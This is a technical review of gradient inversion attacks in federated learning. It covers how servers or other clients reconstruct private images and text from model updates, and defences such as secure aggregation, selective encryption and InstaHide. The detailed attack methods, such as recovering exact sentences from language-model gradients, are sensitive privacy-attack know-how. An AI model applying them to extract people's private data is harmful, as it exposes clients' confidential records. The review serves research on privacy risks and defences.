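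| Client's data | GIAS | GIAS with the added embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| one CIFAR-10 image | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| one face (CelebA) | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| one car (Stanford Cars) | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| four CIFAR-10 images | 12.1 | 21.0 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 images, several local training steps | 10.8 to 11.0 | 13.1 to 13.6 |

On the single CIFAR-10 image, the additional gradients did little for two attacks without a generator. One improved from 15.0 to 16.6, and the other dropped from 12.8 to 12.0. The advantage therefore required both the generator and the additional gradients. Most of it disappeared when the client took several training steps before sending its update.

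Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious because it doesn't change the training procedure or send manipulated weights. It is active by the definition of Geiping and colleagues, under which a passive server may not adapt the architecture to suit the attack. Badiya and colleagues reply that the embeddings also make the model more accurate, so clients would have good reason to accept them. That may be true, but the results for ordinary LoRA are in the middle column.

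### A search without a guarantee

The mismatch that gradient matching minimizes has many local minima, and the starting image determines which one the search reaches. No theorem guarantees that this is the right one, so attackers run the search several times and keep the result with the smallest mismatch. Geiping and colleagues found that results vary more between runs on wider networks, but the best of several runs improves, from 19 decibels with 16 channels to almost 23 with 128. A wider network therefore takes the attacker more computing time but does not protect the client.

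Algebra can rule out some of the wrong local minima. With two examples, dividing weight gradients by bias gradients gives points on the line through them. With larger batches, the points lie in a flat space with more dimensions. Bouros and Liavas compute this space for every fully connected layer. One version of their attack searches only inside the first layer's space, and the other searches over all pixels but adds a penalty for leaving that space. Both compare gradients by angle and use a smoothness term, as Geiping and colleagues do.

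The CIFAR-10 tests of the attack used a three-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. At a batch size of 64, the version with the penalty reached a perceptual distance of 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the cocktail party attack and 0.48 for plain gradient matching. At 256, all three scored close to 0.6. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack did much worse than the cocktail party attack at batch sizes of 32 and above, because at most ten neurons in the second layer were active and the attacker could not compute that layer's space. When the network used a variant of ReLU that never switches off completely, the attack recovered better images than the other two at every batch size.

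In batches of 16, the attack sometimes returned the same photograph twice and missed another, a clear sign that its search had ended in a poor local minimum. Bouros and Liavas then had it look for 32 images, although the batch still contained 16, and kept the best 16. The distance fell from 0.16 to 0.03. The gradient had not changed, so the missing photographs had already been recoverable from it.

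### A plausible image is not a recovered one

When an attack uses a generator, even a failed reconstruction looks realistic. The attacker can compare its gradient with the observed one, but a close match doesn't prove that the reconstruction is correct if several realistic images have nearly the same gradient, as Badiya and colleagues found under LoRA.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove a strong version of this for a related problem, in which the attacker has the weights of a fully trained network but no gradient. When certain networks train for long enough as two-class classifiers, their weights approach a sum of gradients, one for each training example near the decision boundary, each scaled by a multiplier. An earlier attack searches for examples and multipliers that reproduce the weights. It resembles gradient inversion, except that the attacker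 doesn't know the multipliers or the number of examples.

Refael and colleagues show how to turn one solution into others. For example, in a two-layer ReLU network, a training example (2, 1) with multiplier 1 can be replaced by (3, 1) and (1, 1), each with multiplier one half. The new points together contribute exactly what the old one did, as long as both activate the same neurons as the old point and belong to the same class, because the gradient is linear in the input when the set of active neurons is fixed. The attacker can also merge two such examples into one. If the training data do not span the whole input space, the replacements can be arbitrarily far from the real data.

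The theorem excludes prior knowledge of the data by design, but the experiments include attackers with weak priors. On artificial data and CIFAR images, an attacker who knew less about the range of the data started the search further from the real training set and also ended further from it. This result does not carry over directly to federated learning, where the rank of the gradient usually reveals the number of examples, but it does show that much of the original attack's success came from its prior.

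### A perfect prior is not an algorithm

An attacker with a perfect prior would have a model that gives the exact probability of every possible image. The attacker could then use posterior sampling, which draws an image at random from those that fit the observation, with the probabilities that the prior and the observation imply. Gupta and colleagues note that, by any measure of error, this method's error is at most twice that of the best possible reconstruction.

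Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. "Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable" proves that, if one-way functions exist, there are distributions for which a diffusion model can produce new samples quickly but no polynomial-time algorithm can sample the data that fit a partial and slightly noisy observation.

Let f be a one-way function, and let each data point consist of a random bit string s followed by f(s). A computer can easily produce new data points by drawing s and calculating f(s). But to complete a data point from f(s) alone, an attacker must find an input that f maps to f(s), which is hard because f is one-way.

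The proof must ensure that a diffusion model can learn this distribution. Such a model must remove noise at every level, and at medium levels a blurred f(s) could match many different strings, so a small network might fail. Gupta and colleagues therefore hide f(s) in the fine structure of the data. They encode each bit of f(s) as a number drawn from a bell curve and rounded to a fine grid, and the bit determines whether the grid is shifted by half a step. Medium noise blurs the grid completely, so the model can ignore the bits. At low noise, the model can read s directly from the first half and calculate the rest.

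The attacker can always draw samples from the prior until one agrees with the observation, but the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of random bits the observation fixes. It takes about a billion draws for 30 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Gupta and colleagues prove that no general method is much faster, under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

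For gradients, the theorem is only a reason not to expect too much from priors. The observation in the theorem is a list of weighted sums of the data, less than half as long as the data, whereas a gradient is usually much longer and depends on the data in a more complicated way. The hard distribution also contains a cipher, and photographs presumably do not. The theorem rules out an algorithm that turns every good prior into a reconstruction, but one may still exist for photographs.

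### Why text is different

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴, so an attacker could not feasibly test whole sequences one by one.

If the attacker can test each token separately, 20 positions with 50,000 candidates each require only a million tests. The number of tests is then the vocabulary size times the length, instead of the vocabulary size to the power of the length. A finite vocabulary doesn't give this reduction unless the tokens can be tested separately. The inputs of a 3SAT network are binary, but reconstructing them is still NP-hard because an attacker cannot check one variable without the others.

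The simplest test uses the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Only the rows of tokens that the client used get a non-zero gradient, at least if the network has a separate matrix for its output. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses these rows to list the words in the batch, then uses a language model to assemble them into sentences. The attack, FILM, could reconstruct single sentences from batches of up to 128 sentences and, when repeated, about a third of the sentences in a batch of 16. But the language model can also assemble a fluent sentence that was not in the batch. In the paper's example, the client's sentence is "The cat chases the mouse" and the first attempt has the mouse chasing the cat. A later step corrects the order by rearranging words and also using the size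 of the gradient.

Gupta, Huang and colleagues propose freezing the embedding matrix so that it has no gradient. This stops FILM with little loss of accuracy if the model was pretrained on public text.

### Testing tokens against the gradient's span

The next attack, DAGER (Ivo Petrov and colleagues, 2024), did not need the embedding gradients. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) restates DAGER's theory. Language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. In every layer, several weight matrices multiply these lists. The gradient of such a matrix therefore has the same form DX, except that X has one row per token in the batch instead of one row per example.

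Every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If the batch has fewer than d tokens and their sensitivities are linearly independent, the rows span the same space as the token vectors. The vector of any token in the batch therefore lies in this space, while the vectors of other tokens almost never do.

Suppose d = 3 and the batch contains the tokens "cats", with the vector (1, 0, 2), and "sleep", with the vector (0, 1, 1). The server sees only two mixtures of these vectors, (2, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 1). Both lie in the plane where the third number equals twice the first plus the second, so the server can check which tokens in the vocabulary have vectors in that plane.

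| Token | Vector | Twice the first plus the second | Third number | In the plane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | yes |
| dogs | (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 2 | no |
| sleep | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| bark | (2, 1, 1) | 5 | 1 | no |
| run | (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | no |

Five tests are enough. The server does not have to find Q, the matrix that mixes the examples, because it has a complete list of the vectors that X could contain. Finding Q was the main obstacle for images.

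The server also needs the order of the tokens. Suppose the batch has four sentences of 20 tokens and the model adds position information to each token's vector, as GPT-2 does. A million tests then show which tokens occur at each position, up to four per position, one from each sentence. These could be combined into 4²⁰ sentences, or about a trillion, but the server can use the second layer to rule most of them out. In a model that predicts the next word, a token's vector in the second layer depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can build the sentences one token at a time. At each position, it extends each of the four beginnings by each of the four candidates, computes the second-layer vectors and keeps those that lie in the span of the second layer's gradient. This takes only about 300 further tests for all 20 positions.

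The test stops working as the batch approaches d tokens. With 80 tokens and d = 768, a random vector has about a tenth of its squared length inside the span, so true and false tokens are easy to tell apart. With 700 tokens, the share is about nine tenths. With 768 or more, the span is normally the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary passes. Like the rank limits for images, this is a limit on the information in this one gradient matrix.

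### Noise, and models that read in both directions

DAGER accepts a token if its distance from the span is below a small threshold. Noise in the gradient shifts the span, so the true tokens fail the test too. The attack also depends on each token being influenced only by the tokens before it. In encoders, which are often used for classification and search, every token influences every other one from the start. The second-layer test then needs the whole sentence, so the attack must again search the trillion combinations.

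Kalikman and colleagues therefore turn the test into a search. Their attack, TIGER, starts from random token vectors and gradually moves them closer to the spans of the first 15 layers. At the end it replaces each vector with the nearest one in the vocabulary. For encoders it moves all the vectors at the same time. A second term in the objective requires them to cover the whole span, since otherwise several tokens could converge to the same solution.

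On Gemma 3, a next-word prediction model with four billion weights, TIGER did slightly better than DAGER when no noise was added to the gradient. With noise of up to 0.001, TIGER still scored above 70 per cent on a measure of word overlap, while DAGER's score fell almost to zero. On an encoder with 300 million weights, TIGER reached 60 per cent for batches of up to 16 texts.

These scores measure shared words, so a reconstructed text that scores 70 per cent can still lack important names or numbers. The search is again non-convex, so Kalikman and colleagues run 500 random starts of 3,000 steps. They also assume that the server knows the batch size and the length of every text. The starting vectors follow the statistics of WikiText, which also supplied the clients' texts, and this overlap probably helps the attacker somewhat.

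### Past the rank limit

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, attack batches with more tokens than the hidden dimension. Their attacker is another client rather than the server. It compares the model before and after a round to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the summed gradients of the other clients' sentences.

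The attack first lists the tokens from the embedding gradient, as FILM does. It then builds candidate sentences token by token, scoring each extension by how fluent it is according to a language model and how well it matches the gradient of the output matrix, which has one row per token. If a client trained on "the cat sat", the gradient of the row for "sat" contains the network's internal state after reading "the cat". The attacker can compute this state for any candidate beginning and check whether it points in a similar direction to the row's gradient.

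The attacker then tests each candidate sentence by computing the gradient it would have produced and comparing that with the observed gradient, one token at a time. If the sentence is real, every token that occurs in no other sentence should give the same scaling factor. To pass, a candidate needs at least three tokens that agree, one of them near the end of the sentence. The attacker then subtracts the sentence's contribution from the observed gradient, as in the attack on ReLU networks. Tokens it shared with another sentence may now occur in only one remaining sentence, so more sentences can pass.

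The main test used 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens and Pythia-160M, a small language model with a hidden dimension of 768. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly and seven more passes recovered another 49, with no false recoveries. Without the fluency score, which supplies the prior, the attack recovered 48 sentences, and without the comparison with the gradient it recovered none. Across all tests, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the sentences exactly from gradients computed on up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. DAGER and FILM recovered no complete sentence in any test. DAGER failed partly because it uses gradients in which the last token of a sentence leaves no trace.

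This does not contradict the theorem behind DAGER, which concerns the span of an attention gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues use a different matrix, in the first layer's feed-forward part. In their models, the inputs to this matrix depend only on the token, not on its neighbours, so the attacker can calculate them for every token on the list. The attacker then knows X in the product DX, with one row per distinct token, and only has to solve linear equations for D. The solution is unique if the rows of X are linearly independent, which is possible as long as there are no more distinct tokens than neurons in the feed-forward part.

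The rank limit therefore now requires the number of distinct tokens in the batch to stay below the width of the feed-forward part, which is usually four times the hidden dimension. Previously, the total number of tokens had to stay below the hidden dimension itself. The 128 sentences contain up to 2,048 tokens, far more than the hidden dimension of 768, but only 921 are distinct, and the feed-forward part of a model this size has 3,072 neurons. Longer batches also repeat more words, so the number of distinct tokens grows more slowly than the total.

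Recovery can fail even below the new limit, and it approached zero in the largest tests, which had up to 65,536 tokens. The full method also needs an architecture that runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel. On GPT-2, which has a different structure, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which only 38 were real. Precision was also lower for long texts, at 80 per cent when they were limited to 64 tokens and 67 per cent at 96. Every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced the number of recovered sentences to zero, though a TIGER-style attack might tolerate more noise.

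Extra width cannot remove the difficulty caused by common words. The linear equations give one solution per distinct token, so if "the" occurs in a hundred sentences, its solution is the sum of a hundred contributions and matches no single sentence. Peeling can subtract these contributions one sentence at a time, but it stops when no remaining sentence has three tokens that appear in no other remaining sentence.

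## Do the results apply to deployed systems? Local training, secure aggregation and encoded data

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the pilot and concluded that the weights each provider sent might expose patients' data to gradient inversion, although such attacks are not easy. The project did not continue. Valadi and colleagues cite the case as a warning that poor risk assessments can end useful projects. Their own evidence comes from images, but a model that predicts readmissions probably takes tables of numbers as input, and these usually go straight into a fully connected layer.

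Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed published federated systems and industrial software libraries in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* to find out how clients usually train. Batches typically contain 16 to 64 examples, and about 70 per cent of the systems start from random weights. Clients most often take a single local step or make one full pass over their data. The table compares common practice with the conditions under which attackers have reconstructed data exactly.

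| | Exact attacks and theorems | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the client sends | one gradient at weights the server knows | one gradient, or the total change after a pass over the local data |
| Weights | usually random | random or pretrained at first, then increasingly trained |
| First layer | fully connected | convolutions or small patches for images, embeddings for text |
| Examples behind one update | fewer than the layer has neurons | from 16 to many thousands |
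| What the server sees | each client's update | each client's update, or only the sum over clients |

### Several local steps

Suppose a client trains on the single example (2, −1, 3) for two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. A first-layer neuron has a sensitivity of 0.5 in the first step and 0.4 in the second. Its weights change by −0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4) × (2, −1, 3) = (−0.18, 0.09, −0.27), and its bias changes by −0.09. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change returns the example exactly, even though the server never receives the weights the client used to compute the second gradient.

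The same algebra covers larger datasets. Every plain gradient step changes the first layer by a weighted sum of examples, so the total change still has the form DX. X now has one row for every example the client used, and D adds up each example's sensitivities over all the steps. (This fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight separately.)

Local training also makes reconstruction harder in other ways. In the test by McMahan and colleagues, X would have 600 rows, because all 600 of a client's examples contribute to one update. That is three times the width of their small digit network, far beyond what any passive attack has handled. Attacks such as *SPEAR* also need zeros in D, and an entry is now zero only if the neuron was inactive on that example every time the client used it. The server also can't check a candidate batch with a single pass through the network, because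 it doesn't know the client's intermediate weights.

Du and colleagues give a theorem that reconstruction error grows with the number of local steps. It describes an attacker who treats the total change as one gradient, and its formula computes the image from the network's output score. The theorem is weak evidence about real attacks because a single number cannot determine thousands of pixels. Their experiments, which are better evidence, used gradient matching on four CIFAR-10 images, with the client using all four in every step, and measured perceptual distance (lower is better for the attacker).

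| Local steps | Search over pixels | Search through an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Whether the attack fails here depends on the threshold. Du and colleagues regard images above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) consider an image protected only at 0.3 or above, and by that standard every entry in the table is a successful attack.

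In a second test, the client trained on several mini-batches of four images. After ten mini-batches, the distance was about 0.14, whether or not the attacker knew the client's batch size and other settings. Each extra mini-batch also added four new images, so the test does not separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more data. It is still fairly clear that reconstruction gets harder as the client trains on more mini-batches, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that ordinary FedAvg resists gradient matching.

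Fan and colleagues disagree. They tested up to 12 local steps and batches of up to 64, and report high-fidelity reconstructions by a passive server. Their clients used a learning rate of only 0.0001, so the weights hardly move during 12 steps and the total change is very close to a sum of gradients at weights the server knows. A client with a larger learning rate would be harder to attack, but Fan and colleagues point out that too many local steps also harm the model.

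### Trained weights

Training makes an example's sensitivities smaller. Under the usual classification loss, the derivative for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. An untrained network with ten classes gives about 0.1, so the derivative is about −0.9. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9 per cent, the derivative is −0.001, and the example contributes about 900 times less to the gradient than one the network hasn't learned. Exact algebraic methods still work until rounding errors dominate. In a search that compares whole gradients, the examples the network gets wrong will mostly determine how well the gradients match.

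Guo and colleagues add that a trained network gives more similar gradients for different examples, so the search has less information to tell them apart. They also prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the mismatch has a single minimum, but in practice it has many. An upper bound also can't show that larger batches are safer, because the actual error may be much smaller.

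Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers in each of 100 rounds of FedAvg on CIFAR-10. For VGG-11, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed below 10 decibels from about round 15, far too low to recognise anything. They conclude that gradient inversion works only early in training.

That conclusion was too broad. *SPEAR* had already recovered batches of ten digits from a network in training, and *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed reconstructions throughout training. It attributes much of the earlier attacks' difficulty to changes in how many gradient entries are zero. Its attack therefore matches the gradient's direction first, while limiting the number of non-zero entries, and then matches its size. With initial weights that had caused problems for earlier attacks, the largest improvement in reconstruction quality on CIFAR images was from 25.4 to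 47.7 decibels.

### Modern image models

The feasibility study by Valadi and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that ordinary image models resist attack. It gave the attacker most of the advantages a passive server could have: one image per gradient, one local step, known labels and no dropout. The networks had standard designs and were trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Network | Type | Structural similarity to the original (1 is perfect) | What the reconstruction showed |
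|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | transformer with local windows | 0.39 | coarse shapes and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 0.34 | traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | transformer with local windows | 0.34 | traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | hybrid | 0.21 | almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.02 | noise |

The similarity score doesn't distinguish these results well, so Valadi and colleagues also judged the images by eye. When the client's batch contained two images instead of one, even the reconstructions from Swin-T were little more than noise.

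Small design choices greatly affected how much the gradients leaked. Batch normalisation uses the statistics of the client's own data in training mode, but fixed values in inference mode. A ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution leaked recognisable images in training mode. The same network with normalisation after the convolution leaked them only in inference mode. The object detector YOLOv8-nano also leaked only in inference mode, and then only a faint outline of the image. The detectors RetinaNet and DETR resisted the attack in both modes.

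In these tests the server could sometimes compute the batch statistics that earlier attacks had assumed were available. Clients often return running averages, which mix one tenth of the new batch's mean with nine tenths of the old average. If the server sent an average of 0.50 and receives 0.53, the mean of the private batch was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The calculation is exact for one local step. It improved the attack on the vulnerable ResNet, but the attack on the other ResNet still failed.

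Valadi and colleagues think most of these failures come from missing information. They ran attacks on CIFAR-10 that started from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. The attacks reconstructed images accurately from any start on Swin-T and SwinV2-T, whose first layers were adapted to small images. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the reconstruction was only as good as the starting image. This could mean that many images share the same gradient, or that the search stalls near its starting point.

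Valadi and colleagues also tested whether the gradient points towards the true image more than in random directions, but this doesn't settle the question either. For the detectors in training mode, the gradient mostly does not, which is a good explanation of the failed attacks. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T on CIFAR-10, it almost always does, yet the attacks fail. At 224 × 224 pixels, the test does not separate vulnerable networks from resistant ones. The study also used only one target image per setting, and the ImageNet image was chosen because Swin-T leaked it. Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusions do not cover the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging.

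### Missing information or a stuck search?

The first layer of ViT-B/16 gives a reason to think that its gradient contains information about the photograph, even though gradient matching returned noise. The network cuts the photograph into 196 patches of 768 numbers and applies the same fully connected layer to each patch, so the gradient of that layer is again DX, with one row of X per patch. If the patches are linearly independent, and so are their sensitivities, the server can compute the space that the patches span from this gradient alone. It then lacks only a 196 × 196 matrix Q, which has 38,416 numbers compared with the photograph's 150,528. The argument does not apply to Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T, because their 3,136 patches have only 48 numbers each and normally span the whole space.

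Du and colleagues' own results on another network, GoogleNet, also support this. They attacked it once with the full gradient and once with the gradient of a single block that holds 2.3 per cent of the weights. The full gradient gave a worse reconstruction, with a perceptual distance of 0.20 compared with 0.09 for the block. The full gradient includes the block's gradient, so it cannot contain less information, and the search must have caused the difference.

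Fan and colleagues build their attack, FedLeak, on a similar observation. It matches only the largest gradient entries, and at every step it blends the descent direction at the current image with the one at a slightly shifted image, which dampens steps that would overshoot. They argue that earlier attacks failed because they solved the matching problem badly, not because it has many solutions. In a test with a small ReLU network and one image, an older attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. Adding visible noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, so the older attack had not found any solution to the matching problem.

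The test used a fully connected network, whose input can be computed directly by division. The experiment proves that gradient matching can fail when the gradients fully determine the data, but not that they determine the data in other networks. Fan and colleagues extend the argument to convolutional networks because a convolution is a special kind of fully connected layer. This extension is weak because a convolution shares its weights across positions, so each gradient entry sums many contributions. Fan and colleagues also set aside the case in which different batches happen to have the same average gradient, which Pan and colleagues used in their impossibility proof.

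### Secure aggregation

Nothing so far assures a client that reconstructing its data is hard, but cryptography can make it harder. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes secure aggregation as a practical middle ground among defences, because it hides individual updates with less overhead than encrypting all the computation.

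Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have the updates 5, −2 and 4, and do all sums modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. Ana and Ben share 30, Ana and Cleo share 12, and Ben and Cleo share 45.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | + 30 + 12 | 47 |
| Ben | −2 | − 30 + 45 | 13 |
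| Cleo | 4 | − 12 − 45 | 47 |

The numbers sent add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100, which is the sum of the three updates. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about Ana's update from her 47 alone, because some pair of masks would produce 47 from any update. A real update has one such number for every weight. The full protocol also lets the remaining clients reconstruct the masks of any client that disconnects partway through.

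If the masks were truly random and the pairs had agreed on them in private, no amount of computing would help the server. In practice the clients communicate through the server, so they use a key exchange. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Ana picks a secret 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ after division by 23, which is 17. Ben picks 3 and sends 10. Ana computes 10⁷, Ben computes 17³, and both get the remainder 14 after division by 23. They expand this shared number into a long list of masks with a pseudorandom generator.

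This step is secure assuming that nobody who sees only the exchanged numbers can efficiently distinguish the shared number from a random one. (Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, or elliptic curves.) The assumption concerns randomly chosen secrets, so it is about average-case hardness, which the NP-hardness proofs for neural networks could not establish. The assumption is unproven, and a large quantum computer would break the usual versions of it.

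The cryptographic guarantee is much stronger than the factor of N⁹ that Li and colleagues claim for N clients. With standard 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and longer keys add little computation for the clients. N⁹ reaches that size only at about 19,000 clients. The two claims also concern different things, since the cryptography hides Ana's update within the sum, while N⁹ is an estimate of how long one algorithm needs to extract data from the sum itself.

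### What the sum still reveals

Under FedSGD, the sum of the clients' updates is still the gradient of one large batch, so with N clients the server has to attack 32N examples instead of 32. That can be enough to protect the data, particularly images, but it is not always enough for text. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered complete sentences from summed updates. In that case, the attacker doesn't learn which client wrote a sentence unless the sentence itself reveals it.

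The protection weakens when clients take part in several rounds. If Ana drops out of the next round and the others' updates have barely changed, the new sum is about −2 + 4 = 2. The server subtracts this from the earlier 7 and gets Ana's 5. In real training the updates change from round to round, so the result is approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the model converges. The server could also register fake clients. If it controlled Ben and Cleo, it would have their updates and could subtract them from the sum.

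An active server can isolate one client's update more easily. Fan and colleagues point out that it can send the other clients weights that remove their gradients from the sum, for example by setting the first layer's biases so low that no neuron responds. Only the victim's update is then left in the aggregate. Clients can prevent this attack by checking that they all received the same model, but the check does not help if the shared model itself is malicious. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) show in *MineGrad* that clients who fine-tune a downloaded model face this risk, because the server can hide its preparations for the attack in the pretrained weights.

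### Encrypting part of the gradient

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Gu and colleagues report that it can increase communication 10 to 100 times, and computation by similar factors. Selective encryption reduces this overhead by encrypting only the most revealing entries. To identify those entries, they compared four rankings and looked for the smallest encrypted share that stopped each attack. The table gives the results for two of the rankings.

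| Attack and network | Encrypting the largest gradient entries | Encrypting entries that belong to the largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' attack, two small image networks | 20% | not enough |
| LAMP (text search), BERT | 40% | not enough |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 10% | not enough |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 1% | 0.2% |

The largest gradient entries are a good general choice and need no extra computation. Ranking entries by how sensitive they are to the input worked well against the image attack, but for language models even an approximate version took most of an hour to compute.

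These percentages measure how much encryption stops today's attacks, and they don't guarantee security against other attacks. Suppose a network begins with a fully connected layer and the client sends the gradient of one example. All of a neuron's entries are multiples of its sensitivity, so the neurons with the smallest sensitivities have all their entries below the cut-off for encryption. The server needs only one such neuron to recover the example by division, even if the client has encrypted 40 per cent of the gradient. DAGER's figure is probably low for a similar reason. The attack reads a few attention layers, and an attacker who found those encrypted would try others.

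Gu and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the reconstruction error, but these assume that the gradient of the attacker's candidate differs from the true gradient at the encrypted positions. If the visible entries determine the data, a correct candidate's gradient matches everywhere and the bound is zero. Their tests used only single examples, with ten images or at most ten text sequences per dataset. Larger batches might need less encryption.

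### InstaHide

InstaHide is a reason for caution about privacy arguments based on computational hardness. Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora proposed it in 2020 as a way to train on encoded images, so that anyone who reconstructed the training data would recover only the encodings. The client mixes each private image with several others, some from a public collection such as ImageNet, and then randomly keeps or flips the sign of each pixel. It chooses new images to mix in and new signs for each encoding, and mixes the labels in the same proportions as the images.

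Averaging a private image with pixels (0.8, −0.2, 0.4) and a public image with pixels (−0.4, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Random signs might then turn this into (0.2, −0.2, −0.3).

The argument for security was that undoing the mixture resembles a vector version of the subset sum problem. The attacker would have to find which k images out of a collection of N went into the mixture, and the best known general methods take roughly N^(k/2) steps. With four public images out of ImageNet's 14 million, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps per encoding, before the attacker deals with the signs.

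The designers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, each made from two private and four public ones. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke it within months, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* Their attack had four steps:

- They took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the random signs at the cost of one bit per pixel.
- They trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contain the same private image.
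- They used its answers to group the encodings by private image.
- They solved for the pixels of each private image, using the labels to estimate the mixing proportions and treating the public images as noise.

Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, so the noise largely averaged out, and the attack recovered recognisable versions of all 100 images. It did not identify any public images, so it did not have to solve the subset sum problem, which may be as hard as the designers thought. The security argument also considered one encoding at a time, whereas training produces a new encoding of every image in every pass over the data.

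One of the designers, Song, soon wrote a paper with Sitan Chen and others that gave a provable recovery algorithm for random data drawn from a bell curve. The paper also linked InstaHide's security to the average-case difficulty of recovering signals from measurements without their signs. All four designers then took part in the 2021 evaluation of gradient inversion by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, which considered InstaHide when the server sees only gradients. The server then has to reconstruct the encodings before it can decode them, and errors in the reconstruction make decoding harder. The evaluation found that combining InstaHide with gradient pruning made the attack less effective, and it estimated how much computation recovering one image would take. This is a reasonable reply to the attack on the challenge, but it bases the case for security on how well known attacks perform, no longer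 on the difficulty of a hard problem.

### What would settle the matter

A different batch with the same update would prove that the update is missing information. To look for one, a tester can start from the true image and compute the small pixel change that alters the gradient least. If that change does not alter the gradient at all, the tester can follow it to other images with the same gradient. If it has a clear effect, no nearby image shares the gradient, so a search that starts close to the true image and still fails does so because of the search method, not missing information. Du and colleagues already measure how strongly gradients react to small changes in the input, but they average over random changes, which can hide a change that has no effect. Valadi and colleagues propose a related check for future work, testing whether the gradient fits the true image better than decoy images.

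The obvious way to look for the opposite result is to run FedLeak and the attack by Zhu and colleagues on the networks that resisted the attacks tested by Valadi and colleagues, using the same photographs at the same resolution, with clients in training mode and no generator trained on similar images. An attack on ViT-B/16 that starts from the span of its patches would also be worth trying.

If an attack on FedAvg fails, a tester could rerun it with the weights from every local step, which the attacker normally doesn't see. If the attack then succeeds, the missing weights were the obstacle. If it still fails, the more likely causes are the number of examples and the attacker's search for the data.

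Computational hardness is the most difficult protection to establish. Establishing it would require a proof that inverting the updates of ordinary networks on typical data is at least as hard as some average-case problem. Wein's tensor problem is the closest candidate for that problem.
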